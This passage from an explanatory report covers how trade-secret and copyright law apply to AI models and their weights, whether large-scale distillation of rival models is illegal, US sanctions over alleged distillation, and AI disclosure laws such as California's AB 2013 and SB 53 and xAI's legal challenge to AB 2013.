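A developer's choice of public web pages and the proportions in which it mixes them can be secret, even though the pages themselves are not. Expert data also fits the definition well if the vendor and its specialists have promised confidentiality. A developer has a much weaker claim to a dataset that the vendor sells to everyone.

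### Copyright in code and weights

Copyright could be more useful than trade-secret law after a public leak, because it continues to cover every copy. Under trade-secret law, the original thief remains liable, but the developer has little claim against people who find the material once it is common knowledge.

Copyright covers source code written by people, so Anthropic had a legal basis for its takedown requests over Claude Code. But copyright protects the way a program is written, not the ideas behind it, so it gives much less protection against a competitor who rewrites the program in another language.

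No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. An American appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026, according to *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026). Weights may not meet this requirement, because a training program calculates them and nobody chooses the individual numbers. A developer could argue that its staff chose the data, architecture and settings, much as a photographer chooses the scene and leaves the rest to the camera. Meta claimed copyright in its LLaMA weights in 2023, when it asked GitHub to remove a program for downloading leaked copies.

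The rule that copyright requires a human author also means that a model's answers are generally not protected. Even if they were, training on them might be lawful. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not.

### Is mass distillation illegal?

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms are similar. But Tiwari points out that a contract binds only the customer who accepted it. A company that buys saved answers from a data broker may never have agreed to the terms.

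The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers, so it is poorly suited to cases where a distiller has a valid account and pays for every answer.

The argument that distillation is also trade-secret theft relies heavily on *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days, and built a competing service with them. Any visitor could see any single quote, but the appeals court treated the whole database as a possible trade secret. It said the website allowed people to collect "as many quotes as is humanly possible", but that using a bot to collect far more could be improper. In 2024, it confirmed that the defendants had acted improperly.

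A developer could argue that its model is like the database because the developer sells individual answers but deliberately withholds the weights and everything the model learned in training. Toner adds that distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

The opposing argument is that distillation is ordinary reverse engineering, in which someone buys a product, studies how it behaves and builds a competitor. Unlike users of the insurance website, API customers have express permission to send automated requests. The Compulife defendants had also copied part of Compulife's copyrighted code. Each insurance quote was a piece of the database, while a model's answer contains none of its weights.

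The number of requests may also be less persuasive than it first appears. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so the developer would have to prove that one company controlled the accounts.

A developer's trade secret claim would be stronger if the company distilling its model used fraud, because the act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The developer would still have to persuade a court that the model's answers revealed a secret. A company that distils openly through its own account has probably only broken its contract, whereas the campaigns Anthropic describes, which used thousands of accounts opened under false names, might well amount to misappropriation. In May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision directly on the question.

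It is also hard to prove what a customer did with the answers. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Tishler notes that validation and distillation both involve sending many structured requests and saving the answers, so their records may look much the same.

Companies that build on a distilled model could be liable too if they knew, or had reason to know, that it contained someone else's secrets. In September, American agencies publicly accused six Chinese developers of distillation, so American companies that use those developers' open-weight models may find it harder to claim they didn't know.

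### Sanctions instead of lawsuits

The American government can punish foreign companies without winning a trade-secret case. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation used to make smaller, more efficient models was legitimate, but "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" was not (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Moonshot also denied it, and credited K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture.

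Congress has considered making such penalties routine. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of companies responsible for extraction attacks and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). A Senate bill, the BLADE Act, has a similar aim. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were discussing adding some of the BLADE Act's provisions to the annual defence bill. Both bills apply only to foreign companies, so neither would cover one American company distilling another's model. Tiwari proposes a law that would cover this, with exceptions for research and for comparing competing products.

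Lawmakers still need to define distillation attacks. In October, two members of the House introduced a bill that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work with industry on a definition (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

Providers' own defences may currently be doing more than the law to limit distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with Z.AI's plans, who says that better safeguards against distillation partly explain the delay to the company's next flagship model. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did not comment.

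### What developers must disclose

While these laws protect secrets, others require developers to share information about their models. The table covers the main ones.

| Requirement | What it exposes | To whom | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Training data | The public | Types of data, broad amounts, large public datasets and the main websites scraped |
| EU technical documentation | Architecture, methods, data and compute | The Commission's AI Office, on request | Number of parameters, main design choices, training FLOP |
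| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | Training data | The public | A high-level summary of sources, types, size and processing |
| California's frontier-model law (SB 53) | Safety plans and test results | The public; some reports go only to the state | Summaries, with trade secrets removed |
| Illinois's law of July 2026 | Records that auditors inspect | Independent auditors | Potentially far more than a public summary |

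The EU's public summary reveals little about a training recipe. For the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model, the developer would tick a box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, whether it used 11 trillion or 40 trillion. It would not have to publish its filters or the exact proportions of its data. But it would have to name any other models on the market that it used to generate synthetic data, which could embarrass a company that distilled a rival's model.

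The documentation for the AI Office is more revealing, and officials must keep it confidential. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. Developers must publish a summary of their training data that says, among other things, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. The summary might tell her which dataset to check and when xAI collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual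 works.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 17 times as much as the hypothetical model used. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a model. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. A developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but must explain the nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

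### The fight over California's training data law

AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, and xAI is trying to overturn it. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that developers gain an advantage by finding good data that competitors aren't using. It says that consumers care how a model performs, not what is in its datasets, so only competitors would benefit from the dataset summaries the law requires. It also argues that California is taking the company's property without compensation and forcing it to speak.

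In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a high-level summary of training data would reveal any secrets. A company with a new filter can say that it filters its data without describing the filter. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries. Hattingh also thinks the public has good reasons to want the information, such as checking whether a model's data is out of date or contains the questions used to test the model.

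xAI has a better argument about sources than about methods. The name of an unusual supplier takes up one line, and a competitor who learns it can contact the same supplier. Whether AB 2013 requires that much depends on how precisely a summary must identify sources, and xAI says that the law is too vague to tell.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block California's training data disclosure law. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" that it would win, but not that it was likely to win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI might have to describe some of its secrets to the court to give more convincing evidence, though courts can seal such documents.

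xAI appealed, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of its case in November. They had not published a decision by the end of that month. Congress could also settle the dispute, since one draft bill would override AB 2013 for at least three years.

A ruling on climate reporting suggests that the Constitution's protection of free speech could limit what developers must disclose as much as trade secret law does. On 9 November, the same appeals court let California require companies to report their own emissions but found that the state probably could not make them publish predictions about climate risk (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026)). Facts about training data look more like emissions reports, but a developer's judgement about catastrophic AI risk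 looks more like a climate risk prediction, so SB 53 could be vulnerable to a free speech challenge even though it exempts trade secrets.

### Do secrecy and oversight conflict?

Toner argues that the information governments and the public most need overlaps little with trade secrets. Her list includes test results, the goals developers train their models to pursue, the reasoning behind claims that a model is safe, data on how the company uses AI internally, and whistleblowers' reports. None of these requires a developer to publish its weights, datasets or training recipes.

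The information developers disclose mostly doesn't help competitors, but the more detailed it is, the more it can help them. Test results can show competitors that an approach works, as OpenAI's graphs for o1 did. A report on how much AI speeds up a company's research could reveal which tasks the company has automated. A convincing explanation of why a model is safe may have to describe how the developer trained it. The developer can usually publish the conclusion and share the sensitive details only with someone it trusts.

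Public disclosure lets the most people check a claim, but competitors can read it too, and the developer can't take it back. This kind of disclosure suits a model's intended goals and summaries of tests. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports AB 2013 in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that a few companies control what people know about increasingly important systems.

Toner recommends that developers tell the government directly about such things as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each additional copy of a secret can leak, but the secret was already at risk inside the company. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a document in a given year, and an agency with a copy has an independent 2% chance of losing it. The chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%. Sharing the document is a more serious risk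 if the agency is much less secure than the developer.

An auditor can work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement, so sensitive records don't have to leave it. For example, an auditor could search the training data for test questions and publish only whether the model's test scores are reliable. But the public has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, which is harder if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

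Audits also help check whether developers are using trade-secret exemptions properly. An auditor with access to the original safety report can tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a valuable method or an embarrassing test result, but someone reading the redacted version can't.

Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, says that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and undergo independent reviews. Lau and colleagues report that one of the Act's sponsors was working on a version with disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. That version would give outsiders some of the information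 Toner considers most important, but auditors might also see research methods that companies especially want to keep secret.
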